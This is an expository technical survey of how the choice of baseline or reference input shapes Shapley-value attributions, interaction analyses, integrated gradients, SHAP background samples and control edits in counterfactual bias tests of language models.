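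With **independent averaging**, the tester fills in the work experience of other applicants, chosen at random regardless of age, and averages the predictions. Some combinations will be absurd, such as a 20-year-old with 35 years of experience. The resulting Shapley values are called marginal or interventional. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), they equal the average of the single-reference Shapley values computed with each person in the data as the reference.

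With **conditional averaging**, the tester averages only over values that fit the inputs they kept, in this case the work experience of other 20-year-olds.

An averaged result still depends on a baseline, because the tester has to choose which population of inputs to average over. In 2a + 3bc, turning on b adds 1.5 on average if c is on half the time, but only 0.3 if c is on 10 percent of the time. Many statisticians measure from the average output instead of from "off". With every input on half the time, they would report an effect of +0.75 when b is on and −0.75 when it is off, so the difference between on and off is still 1.5.

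The three approaches sometimes agree. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that for a linear function, independent averaging gives the same effects as a single reference that sets every input to its average. If the inputs are statistically independent, conditional and independent averaging agree for any function. When inputs are correlated, as they are in most real data, conditional averaging can assign an effect to an input that the system never uses.

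The smallest example is f = a. Suppose that a is on half the time, that another input b always equals a, and that both are now on. The expected output is 0.5 before the tester knows either input. Learning either one raises it to 1, because b reveals a, and learning the other then adds nothing. Each input therefore contributes 0.5 in one order and 0 in the other, which average to a Shapley value of 0.25.

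| How the tester handles absent inputs | Output with both absent | Shapley value of a | Shapley value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference, both off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent averaging | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional averaging | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional averaging also gives an interaction of −0.5 between a and b, even though the system uses only one of them, because the two inputs carry the same information. If b matched a only 90 percent of the time, b would still get 0.2 and a would get 0.3.

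Fumagalli and colleagues saw this in an experiment with four inputs, one of which was irrelevant to the output. They fitted a model of the correct form and varied the correlation between the inputs. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional averaging gave the irrelevant input as large an effect by itself as the three relevant ones. When they measured what each input added to the other three, all the effects were small, because the other three already contained most of its information.

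### Arguments for each choice

A single reference is best when the tester has a specific comparison in mind, such as why one applicant got a loan and another did not. It needs no assumptions about the population and only one run of the model for each set of inputs. Owen points out that a system's default settings, where they exist, make a natural reference. The weakness is that all the results depend on one point. Geneticists have a similar dispute over whether to measure mutations from one reference sequence or from an average over many.

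Independent averaging reduces the dependence on one reference point and still gives no credit to an input that the model doesn't use. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this in general, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows it for linear models, where an input with a coefficient of zero always gets zero. Independent averaging is therefore suitable for finding out which inputs a model uses. However, it only changes the values given to the model. Changing an applicant's recorded work experience does not show what would happen if the applicant worked for longer, since they would also be older.

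The main objection to both methods is that they can test a model on impossible inputs. Mase and colleagues give the examples of a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than their diastolic pressure, and a person who graduated before being born. A model has seen few or no such cases in training, so its outputs for them may be erratic. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, argues that these outputs have little practical relevance. It attributes the continued popularity of independent averaging to simpler computation and convenient software.

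Conditional averaging avoids impossible inputs and can reveal indirect use of information. A lender's model may not take an applicant's race as an input but may use their neighborhood, from which race is often easy to guess. A single reference or independent averaging would give race a value of zero. Mase and colleagues propose a conditional method, cohort Shapley, that can give race a nonzero value even if it was not in the training data. For each set of inputs, the method averages the model's predictions for everyone in the data who resembles the applicant on those inputs. It needs only a record of real cases and predictions, so an auditor who cannot run the model can still use it.

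But race could get a nonzero value even if the model doesn't infer anyone's race, for example if it uses income and income varies with race. Testers also rarely know which values occur together and how often. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution usually has to be estimated, so errors in that estimate become errors in the explanation.

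The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. If a and b are always equal, a system that returns a and one that returns b behave identically on every input that occurs. Independent averaging gives all the credit to a in the first system and to b in the second, while conditional averaging gives both systems the same explanation. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses conditional values, discusses a similar example and presents the choice as one between the information in an input and the model's algebraic dependence on it. An auditor needs the algebraic dependence to learn whether deleting a column of data would change a model's decisions, and the information to learn which facts about a person predict those decisions.

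### The claim that networks use few interactions

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University make the stronger claim that trained neural networks contain only a few important interactions, as measured by Harsanyi dividends, and that these are the basic patterns the networks use. If so, a black-box tester could describe the reasoning behind an answer by listing a few interactions.

In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) trained networks on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, masked different combinations of each input's parts, and calculated the effects. Only about 20 to 80 effects per input were larger than 5 percent of the largest one. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested three language models the same way, masking combinations of ten words in each of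 1,000 sentences. About 30 of the 1,024 possible sets of words had substantial effects in two of the models, and about 50 did in the third. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports the same pattern in eleven language models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B.

The short list is the interesting part of the claim, because the full list would reproduce the output of any function for every masked version of the input. The 1,024 effects are just another way of writing the 1,024 outputs. Li and Zhang ask whether the effects might be only a mathematical transformation, and answer that many of the same interactions recur across different inputs and in different networks trained for the same task.

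Ren, Gao and colleagues also proved that a network must have few substantial interactions if it meets three conditions. It must have no interactions above a certain size, its average confidence in the right answer must rise as the tester reveals more of the input, and that confidence must not collapse when parts of the input are masked. In their experiments, the third condition typically required the network to keep at least 35 to 54 percent of its gain in confidence over a fully masked sentence when half the words were masked. Between 85 and 90 percent of the sentences met the rising-confidence condition. The rest also had few interactions, though the proof does not cover them.

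All three conditions concern how the network behaves on masked inputs, which depends on what the tester uses as a mask. Li and Zhang used average values for tables and photographs, zero for handwritten digits, and the center of the object for three-dimensional shapes. Finding a good substitute for a missing part is a practical problem, and even the number of interactions depends on the choice.

Ren, Gao and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes the sky if any one of several patches is blue. With ten patches and a baseline where all are masked, the formula gives 1,023 effects of equal size, one for every possible group of patches. With a baseline where all are visible, it gives only one effect for the same rule, because the answer changes only when all ten patches are masked.

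The researchers address this by looking for two types of interaction. An AND interaction appears only when all its inputs are present, and an OR interaction appears when at least one is. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) shows that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the actual and reference inputs exchanged. A list with both types therefore uses two reference inputs at once. The researchers included both to get shorter lists, which is a reasonable way to find a compact description but makes the shortness of the list weaker evidence about the network.

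*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) goes further and searches for the masking values that produce the fewest interactions. Its example is the function (x − 2)(y − 3), where x is 3 and y is 4. Masking values of 2 and 3 give a single interaction of 1. Masking values of 1 and 1 give a starting output of 2, separate effects of −4 and −3, and an interaction of 6. The Shapley values change from 0.5 each to −1 for x and 0 for y.

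When the inputs go from the masking values of 1 and 1 to 3 and 4, the output falls from 2 to 1, and Shapley values of −1 and 0 correctly divide that fall. Ren, Zhou and colleagues call these masking values incorrect, but that judgment holds only if the simplest description must be the true one, which they assume, citing Occam's razor. Their method got every Shapley value right on a set of artificial functions, compared with 83 percent for masking with zeros, but they used the same principle to decide which answers were right.

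The simplest description may not be unique either. Consider f = ab + (a or c), where "a or c" is 1 if at least one of them is on. Every reference input gives at least three nonzero effects, and two give exactly three. With a and c on and b off, changing b alone has an effect but changing c alone does not. With only c on, the reverse is true, so looking for the shortest list of effects does not settle which of the two reference inputs to use. Ren, Zhou and colleagues found that their searches on real data mostly reached similar masking values from different starting points, though a few cases had more than one solution.

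Their measurements show that the masking value matters in real networks. They masked random parts of 20 handwritten digits and 20 small photographs, then divided the total strength of the interactions that remained or newly appeared by the total strength in the original images. Lower ratios are better. Masking with zeros gave 1.17 for the digits and 0.66 for the photographs, average values gave 0.30 and 0.80, and the learned values gave 0.22 and 0.12.

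Words that the tester never masks are also part of the reference input. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models multiple-choice questions and calculated the interactions among the words of each question and its options. They then made small changes to the surrounding template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and recalculated the interactions. For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Even in the examples where the model's answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of the important interactions changed sign or at least doubled or halved.

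Each of these shifts is an interaction between the question's words and the template, by the rule for changing the reference input. Qin and colleagues interpret the shifts as hidden instability in the models, and they found that interactions among many words were the least stable. Random error may explain part of that pattern. An interaction among k words combines 2^k outputs, so if every output contains an independent random error, the variance of the interaction is 2^k times the variance of a single error. The typical error in an interaction is then twice that of a single output for two words and 32 times for ten.

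## Choosing what replaces a removed word, pixel or feature

These calculations all need a model's outputs for inputs with parts missing, but most models can't run on such inputs. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, and a credit model needs one for every column. The tester has to fill the gap with something, so they always measure the effect of replacing the original part with its substitute.

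*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) cites an observation by Ancona and colleagues that any value used to mark a gap could also occur in an ordinary input. For example, a classifier cannot distinguish a pixel that the tester blacked out from one that was black in the photograph.

### Words

Language models accept text of any length, so a tester can delete a word and use a prompt that doesn't mention it as the baseline. But deleting "lawyer" from the prompt about Dave also breaks the grammar and shifts every later word to an earlier position, and the model may respond to either change. Deleting the whole phrase fixes the grammar but removes more than the tester wanted to study.

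A placeholder keeps the other words in position. Qin and colleagues used a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. In "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, they replaced "green" with the mask token. The input then shows that a word is there but not which word. Qin and colleagues say this cancels the word's meaning while keeping the input familiar to the model, but they don't test that claim. It is plausible for models such as BERT, which were trained to fill in masked words. Most chatbots were trained to predict the next word and may never have encountered a mask token.

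Padding tokens have a similar weakness. Software adds them to short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length, and it normally makes the model ignore them. Training therefore doesn't prepare the model to process one in the middle of a sentence.

Replacing a word with a plausible alternative, such as "lawyer" with "doctor", keeps the input natural, and the test then compares one profession with another. Averaging over many professions makes the result depend less on any one of them. Some testers might have a second language model fill the gap from context, but that model can restore the removed information. If the prompt also mentions Dave's law firm, the model will usually choose "lawyer" or "attorney", and his profession will seem not to matter.

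### Pixels

Black is the usual substitute for a removed pixel. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so the pixel gets no credit. In a photograph of a black dog on snow, an explanation method therefore divides the credit among the rest of the picture. Using the average color causes the same problem for pixels of that color.

Black or gray patches can also make the picture unlike anything in training. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the patches themselves rather than the loss of what they cover. The outline of a patch can also carry information, since a patch that exactly covers a dog has the dog's shape.

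A blurred copy of the picture looks more natural. Blurring removes detail, so it suits a question about fur or feathers, but it leaves colors and large shapes in place. A blurred sky is still blue, so a classifier that recognizes skies by their color may give almost the same output for both pictures, leaving the tester little difference to explain.

One way to deal with unfamiliar patches is to train a new model on pictures with the supposedly important pixels removed. If its accuracy falls much further than that of a model trained on pictures with random pixels removed, those pixels probably carried useful information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this as one of the more defensible tests of an explanation. However, the test needs the training data and a new training run for every measurement, and it evaluates the new models instead of the original one.

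### Columns in a table

Zero is a sensible replacement value for some features but not for others. An applicant can have zero late payments, but no living patient has a blood pressure of zero. Morasso and colleagues discuss a model that uses the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region, to identify Alzheimer's disease. A baseline of zero would compare each patient with someone who has no hippocampus.

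The average avoids such extremes, but it may not match any real applicant. If half the applicants own a home, the average value for home ownership is one half, which no applicant has. Software often makes this worse by splitting one question into several columns, such as a yes-or-no column for each occupation. A tester who replaces those columns separately can create an applicant with two occupations or none. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, avoid this by replacing the whole answer at once.

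Independent averaging replaces a removed feature with values from real rows of data, known as the background sample. Removing a feature then means treating the applicant's value as unknown and guessing it from the population. Apart from the risk of impossible combinations of values, the main difficulty is choosing which rows to use and how many.

### Integrated gradients from three starting images

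The clearest evidence that the substitute matters for images comes from integrated gradients, a popular method for dividing credit among pixels. Like many black-box methods, it measures from a reference input, so experiments with it are relevant to the choice of reference. The method itself is not a black-box test, because it uses gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input, and calculating them requires access to the network's internals.

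The method moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the actual input x and averages the slopes along the way:

credit for input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average slope of f for input i between x′ and x

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) to show why averaging the slope is useful. The output rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a tester who looked only at that point would conclude that x hardly matters. Integrated gradients averages the slope from 0 to 1 and attributes the full 0.993 to x.

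*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two variants that take different routes from x′ to x. Guided integrated gradients first changes the pixels with the smallest slopes. Spectral integrated gradients, which the paper introduces, adds the picture's dominant patterns first and the fine detail later.

They ran all three on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, using one classifier, ResNet18. To score a method, they ranked the pixels by the credit it gave them, then ran two separate tests, adding pixels in that order in one and removing them in the other. A good ranking makes the classifier's confidence rise quickly as pixels are added and fall quickly as they are removed. The score is the difference between the two results, so higher is better.

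| Method | From a black image | From the average color | From a blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The new method beats integrated gradients by 0.189 when the starting image is black, but by only 0.010 when it is a blurred copy. When the starting image is the average color, the guided method comes first. A researcher who tried only the black image would credit the new method with a large improvement, almost all of which could be had by changing the starting image. The new method still has the highest average across the three starting images and varies the least, which helps someone who doesn't know which one to choose.

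The same problem affects the paper's main comparison, where different methods start from different images. On the same classifier, a method that gradually removes blur scored 0.312 starting from a blurred image, while integrated gradients scored 0.159 starting from a black one. Integrated gradients reached 0.304 when it also started from a blurred image, so most of the gap may be due to the starting image.

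These scores also depend on a baseline, because the scorer has to fill in pixels that have been removed or not yet added. A scorer who starts from a blurred picture may favor explanations that also start from one. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of baseline can change which method scores best, but not that blurred baselines are more accurate.

### Background samples in SHAP

SHAP, a widely used set of methods for estimating Shapley values, usually replaces removed features with values from a background sample. The versions that Hwang and colleagues studied need only a model's outputs, so they are black-box tests. The researchers kept the model and the input fixed, drew a new background sample of 100 rows for each of five runs, and checked whether the explanations agreed.

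A model gave a German loan applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad credit risk. One run listed the size of the loan, the applicant's existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the most important features. Another listed savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. Based on these two runs, the applicant would get entirely different advice about what to improve. This applicant's results were unusually unstable. For the typical applicant in the same data, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

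Larger datasets did not guarantee more stability. Hwang and colleagues also explained a neural network's predictions for 9,000 borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset. For 68 percent of them, the five runs did not all agree on the most important feature, compared with 8 percent of the German applicants and 11 percent of patients in a diabetes dataset.

The Shapley values moved little between runs, but many features probably had similar values, so a small shift was enough to change their order. This is a problem for a lender who tells applicants the top three reasons for a refusal, because those reasons could change from one run to the next. A researcher who reads all the values may not notice the change in order.

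Using more background rows usually makes the results more consistent. For the 9,000 borrowers, two runs disagreed about which features belonged in the top three in 49 percent of comparisons when the runs used 100 rows, and in 19 percent when they used 1,600. People use small samples because the computation is slow. One run with 100 rows took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

Some of the variation arises because SHAP tries only a sample of the possible combinations when there are many features. The researchers could not fully separate this effect from that of the background, but their results with all the training data as background give some idea of its size. In the diabetes data, where SHAP could try every combination of the eight features, the disagreement disappeared. In the German data, where it tried at most 1,024 of 65,536 combinations, two runs still disagreed about the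 top three features in roughly 9 to 13 percent of comparisons for neural networks.

A tester can also get stable explanations by replacing the sample with a summary. The K-means method groups similar rows and represents each group by one typical row, which may not match any real person. Explanations from this summary barely changed between runs. But for a decision tree that predicted the borrowers' defaults, their top three features differed from those based on the full training data in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for random samples. The summary represents a different population, so its explanations consistently measure features against a different baseline. Testers who check only whether their runs agree would prefer the summary to a random sample, even if they wanted to know about the full population.

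### Zeros and padding tokens

Changing the substitute sometimes leaves the main conclusion intact. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) introduced three methods for estimating how much each token, a word or piece of a word, influences a language model's next word. They compared these with integrated gradients and another older method on six models and two tasks: predicting the last word of a story passage and of a translation from German.

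For each method, the researchers removed the 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens that it ranked highest and measured how much less likely the correct word became. They first replaced the removed tokens with zeros, then repeated the test with padding tokens. They made these changes to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, so this was not a black-box test either.

On the LLaMA and Qwen models, one of the new methods came first in all eight combinations of model and task, whether the removed tokens were replaced with zeros or with padding tokens. The choice of substitute did change the damage scores. For the larger Qwen model on the story passages, the best method scored 1.55 with zeros and 2.24 with padding tokens, where a higher score means that removing the tokens did more damage.

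The ranking was less stable on the Gemma models. For the smaller model on story passages, the methods scored between 0.69 and 1.67 with zeros, but all scored 0.80 or 0.81 with padding tokens. For the larger model on translations, integrated gradients beat the best new method 1.34 to 1.20 with zeros but lost 0.42 to 0.48 with padding tokens.

Liu and colleagues changed the substitute only when scoring explanations, while Kim and colleagues changed the reference used to produce them. The agreement on LLaMA and Qwen is therefore evidence that the scoring was robust, but it doesn't show that an explanation would stay the same if its reference changed.

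### Rules for a correct reference

Several researchers have looked for a rule for choosing the reference. Choosing by best score gives different answers for different methods. In the table above, integrated gradients scored best with a blurred copy, the guided method with the average color and the spectral method with black.

A classifier may strongly favor one class when given a black image, even though people often treat that image as neutral because it looks empty to them. Morasso and colleagues argue that a neutral baseline should meet three conditions: the model gives both classes a probability of 50 percent, the baseline resembles the real data, and it is the closest point to the input that meets the first two conditions.

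Their search for neutral points needs only the model's outputs, so black-box testers could use it too. It starts from an input and steps toward a random example of the other class, taking larger steps when the predicted probability is further from 50 percent. If the model now predicts the other class, the search steps back toward an example of the first. It stops when the probability is close enough to 50 percent.

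The first two conditions rule out references that already favor one answer or that the model has never learned to handle. Choosing the closest point keeps the path from crossing the boundary between the classes several times, which would mix the slopes from separate crossings. The researchers tested the rule on artificial data with two or three features and on simulated brain images. Their preferred reference gave every feature positive credit, while poorly placed references gave a mix of positive and negative credit.

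But a simple loan model shows why positive credit is no sign of a better explanation. Suppose the model adds an applicant's income and savings, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and approves totals above zero. An applicant with an income of 1.5 and savings of −0.5 has a total of 1. Two possible references both have a total of zero:

| Reference | Income | Savings | Credit for income | Credit for savings |
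|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Closest borderline applicant | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both explanations are correct. The applicant's savings count against them compared with the average applicant, but in their favor compared with someone who has even less. In a linear model like this one, using the closest borderline point as the baseline always gives features positive credit, because the shortest path from that point to the input changes every feature in the direction that raises the score. This choice of baseline can therefore hide a feature that weakens the case for approval compared with the average applicant.

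The closest point also depends on the units. If the tester recorded savings in units half as large, the closest borderline applicant would change, and the credit would become 0.8 for income and 0.2 for savings. The rule has no obvious counterpart for a language model that chooses among thousands of possible next words.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more modestly that dependence on the reference is a fault only if researchers don't state their reference or if they present their result as the only correct one. That seems right for the loan model, where the choice of reference depends on whom the tester wants to compare the applicant with, and no rule or score can decide that.

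### What a report must state

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist for researchers to state the assumptions behind their explanations, including what absence means, what the reference is and how they altered the input. The answers have to be more exact than "we masked the word" or "we used a zero baseline" for others to repeat the analysis. Image software often subtracts the average color before a picture reaches the network, so a value of zero means black if it is set before that step and the average color if it is set after. Researchers who use a blurred reference have to report the width of the blur.

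For text, a report should give the exact substitute, say whether it preserves the length of the prompt, and include the surrounding text that stayed fixed. It should also say whether the tester removed words or tokens. Qin and colleagues chose words because models divide text differently. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B treats it as one. If the report ranks several methods, it should also name the substitute used to score them.

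For tables, readers need to know which population the background rows came from, how many rows there were, how the tester chose them and how many combinations of features the software tried. Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis and reporting how much each feature's value and rank varied. For the German applicant, the number of existing credit lines ranked anywhere from second to eleventh, and a single run would not have shown this range.

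Reporting the random seed, the number meant to make a random procedure repeatable, may not be enough. Hwang and colleagues found that when the software tried only some of the combinations, its seed setting did not control which ones. Testers who want others to reproduce their numbers should therefore save the background rows, the altered inputs and the model's outputs.

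## Choosing a control edit when one factor in a prompt is changed

Testers of language models rely heavily on swaps, partly because replacing a word, such as "lawyer" with "doctor", leaves no gap to fill. In counterfactual prompting, a tester changes one factor in a prompt, keeps everything else the same, and treats any change in the output as sensitivity to that factor. For example, to test whether a model's diagnoses depend on the patient's gender, a tester changes "he" to "she" and "male" to "female" throughout the patient's description and counts how often the diagnosis changes.

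In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the gender in 919 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions, leaving out those where gender was medically relevant. They tested two models trained on the outputs of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. In the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, the swap flipped 14.9 percent of the answers. When they had another model reword one sentence of each question instead, changing about the same share of tokens, 14.1 percent of the answers flipped. The difference between the two rates is well within chance, but without the rewording as a control, the 14.9 percent would have looked like a serious bias.

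The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, flipped 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the rewording. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038, the probability of an excess at least this large if the swap had no more effect than the rewording). The model therefore probably responds more to gender than to wording, but the excess is only 1.4 of the 7.4 percentage points.

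### Several changes in one edit

A gender swap changes both the patient's gender and the words of the prompt, and the model may respond to either. The new words may be rarer, or fit the rest of the sentence less well. A tester can also make the swap in many ways, such as changing the pronouns, the first name or a label like "male". A first name may also suggest the patient's age, class or ethnicity. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment because it combines the factor under study with the wording that expresses it.

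Medical statisticians have the same problem. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which can mean giving breast milk alone or with supplements, from the breast or a bottle, for a few weeks or for months. The effect on a baby's weight at three months depends on which the mother does. Unless a treatment has one well-defined meaning, researchers are comparing what *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* calls "different treatments under the same label". The effect of "gender" on a diagnosis is ambiguous in the same way.

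Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested language models on hiring, lending and university admissions, often with several versions of the same edit. Some versions changed pronouns, some changed first names, and some added phrases such as "male Director". In the hiring task, Claude Sonnet 4 favored women by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points across four versions, without giving gender as a reason. Chance may explain part of the difference between versions. The researchers also used a language model to look for edits that changed more than the intended factor, and this check removed 42 percent of the factors they had planned to test.

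One response is to report the effect of changing the pronouns instead of the effect of gender. Another is to try many versions of the edit and check whether the results are similar. Yang and colleagues instead measure the effect of a harmless change of wording and compare the effect of the gender swap with it.

### From no control to a matched paraphrase

The most lenient baseline is no change at all. Any flip rate above zero then counts as sensitivity, so almost every language model would be classed as sensitive to almost any factor.

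**Repeated sampling** is a stricter baseline, in which the tester runs the original prompt several times to measure how often the model's answers differ. A model that answers "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" otherwise will give different answers in 42 percent of pairs of runs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a flip rate of 42 percent after an edit wouldn't be evidence that the edit had any effect. Testers can avoid most of this noise by making the model always choose its most probable next word. This doesn't remove sensitivity to wording, because a model can consistently give one answer to the original prompt and another to a reworded version.

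A **fixed sentence** control adds the same irrelevant statement to every prompt. For questions about whether patients needed care, Yang and colleagues added "A family member came with me to the appointment." This control detects a model that reacts to any change, but it stays the same small size even when the edit under study rewrites half the text. The sentence also may not be entirely irrelevant, since a patient who has an appointment and brings a relative could seem more seriously ill.

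The strictest of the four is a **matched paraphrase**, which keeps the meaning and alters the same share of tokens as the edit under study:

share changed = (tokens inserted + deleted + replaced) / tokens in the original prompt

In one 58-token message, a 28-year-old woman asks why her arms hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, or 1.7 percent. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" in the description of the ache. A language model wrote the paraphrases, revising each one with feedback until the percentage of tokens changed was within half a percentage point of the swap's. If it hadn't succeeded after 50 attempts, the researchers kept the closest attempt that didn't change more than the swap did.

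The control edit needs to match the size of the edit being tested because larger paraphrases flip more answers. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5 percent of the tokens flipped 6 percent of its answers, and those that changed 60 percent flipped 14 percent. A tester who compared a one-word gender swap with a thorough rewrite could therefore miss a real bias.

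Matching two edits by token count is still crude. Replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" changes an adverb, while swapping the patient's gender changes a fact about the patient. Changing another fact in a way that should not affect the answer, such as making the patient a year older, would be more like the gender swap, though not every prompt contains a suitable fact.

### Size and direction

The flip rate is the simplest measure of a change in output, but it misses changes too small to alter the answer, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95 to 85 percent.

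The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) registers such changes. Let P be the probabilities of the possible answers before the edit, Q the probabilities after it, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

where each sum runs over the possible answers k. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For the fall from 95 to 85 percent it is about 0.02.

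Neither measure shows direction. For that, Yang and colleagues use a regression in which each edit has a sign. If the edit changes a man into a woman, d is +1, and if it changes a woman into a man, d is −1. Let Δ be the log-odds of an answer after the edit minus the log-odds after the control edit. The model is

Δ = β · d + error

Because d is always +1 or −1, the estimate of β is the average of d · Δ. It is far from zero only if the edits shift the answer in a consistent direction.

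Four invented biographies, all of men, show why the direction of a change matters. A model classifies each person as a professor or a nurse, and log-odds above zero mean it chooses professor. Rewriting the biographies to describe women lowers the log-odds by 0.5 in all four cases, while paraphrasing them shifts the log-odds by 0.5 in a random direction, up in two cases and down in two.

| Original log-odds | After the gender swap | After the paraphrase |
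|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.3 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The gender swap and the paraphrase each flip two answers out of four. The average size of the shift is 0.5 for both, and the average JSD is about 0.011 for both. A tester who used only these measures would conclude that the swap did no more than the paraphrase, because they don't capture the direction of the shift. The swap made every one of these people look less like a professor, with an average signed shift of −0.5. The paraphrase's shifts went in both directions and averaged 0.

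Each measure has its own significance test. For JSD, the tester subtracts the control edit's divergence from the other edit's for each prompt, then uses a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. A flip rate is one number for the whole set of prompts, so the tester uses a bootstrap. The tester draws a new set of prompts at random from the old one, allowing repeats and keeping both edits of each prompt together, then recalculates the difference in flip rates. After 1,000 draws, the p-value is the share in which the difference was zero or less. For the regression, a tester who predicted the direction in advance checks whether β has the predicted sign. Anyone who runs many tests also has to lower the significance threshold, since one test in twenty will pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Yang and colleagues divided 0.05 by the number of tests in each group,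 which gives about 0.004 for groups of 12.

In simulations with a known true effect, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed. The difference in detection was largest when a model almost always gave the same answer. JSD requires answer probabilities, which many companies don't provide, but testers can estimate them by sampling each prompt many times, at a higher cost.

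### Medical triage with three controls

The choice of control changed most of the conclusions when Yang and colleagues reanalyzed a study of medical triage. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) had altered gender and writing style in descriptions of patients, then asked language models and clinicians whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as lab tests. It reported that these edits influenced the models more than the clinicians.

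The reanalysis used 100 of these descriptions, two Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and four edits. Two edits swapped or removed the patient's gender. The other two added uncertain language, such as "maybe" and "I think", or colorful language, such as "really" and exclamations. Each edit was tested in six cases, one for each combination of three questions and two models. The table shows the number of cases in which the edit had a significantly larger effect than the control.

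| Edit | Larger than repeated sampling | Larger than a matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gender removed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Uncertain language | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Colorful language | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Total | 14 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

A tester who controlled only for random sampling would report 14 effects, 12 of which would not be significant with paraphrases as the control. The second column also uses a lenient criterion, since it counts a case if any of five measures was significant. Across all five measures, 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for colorful language and the smaller model.

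Some of the drop from 14 to 2 may come from differences between the tests. The sampling comparison used ten sampled answers per prompt and checked whether the original and edited prompts gave different answers. The paraphrase comparison used the models' probabilities for two of its five measures and a majority vote of three sampled answers for the others. It also tested whether one change was larger than another, which is harder to show than that a change occurred. The researchers didn't try to separate the two explanations.

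Both gender effects in the first column came from the larger model. For the question about managing at home, the swap changed the two models' answers by almost the same amount, a JSD of about 0.02. But the larger model's answers varied less than half as much from one run to the next, so a change of that size counted as significant only for the larger model. Using a model's own variability as the baseline can therefore make a steadier model look more biased.

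Style effects looked much larger when the control was the fixed sentence than when it was the matched paraphrases. For the same question, colorful language flipped the smaller model's answers at a rate 26 percentage points higher than the fixed sentence did, but only 17 points higher than the matched paraphrases did. For the larger model, the gaps were 10 and 2 points. Both comparisons use the same answers to the colorful prompts, so the whole difference comes from the control. The gender edits, which change few words, were not significantly different from the fixed sentence either.

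The paraphrases were a poor match for the style edits. Colorful language typically changed about half as many tokens as the original contained, and in the message about sneezing it made 222 token changes to a 58-token text. Of the 196 edits that changed more than 20 percent of the tokens, only 43 got a paraphrase within the permitted margin. The rest got one that changed too little. Style edits can more easily show a larger effect than a paraphrase that is too small, which strengthens the finding that uncertain language did no more than a paraphrase and slightly weakens the finding for colorful language. For the gender edits, 196 of the 200 paraphrases were within the margin.

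A control this strict might hide even real effects, so the researchers also tested a change that had to produce one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped 87 percent of the smaller model's answers and 96 percent of the larger one's, far more than paraphrases did. When they instead made the patient a year older and asked the same question, the larger model showed no effect. The smaller model showed none on four of the five measures and a borderline one on the fifth.

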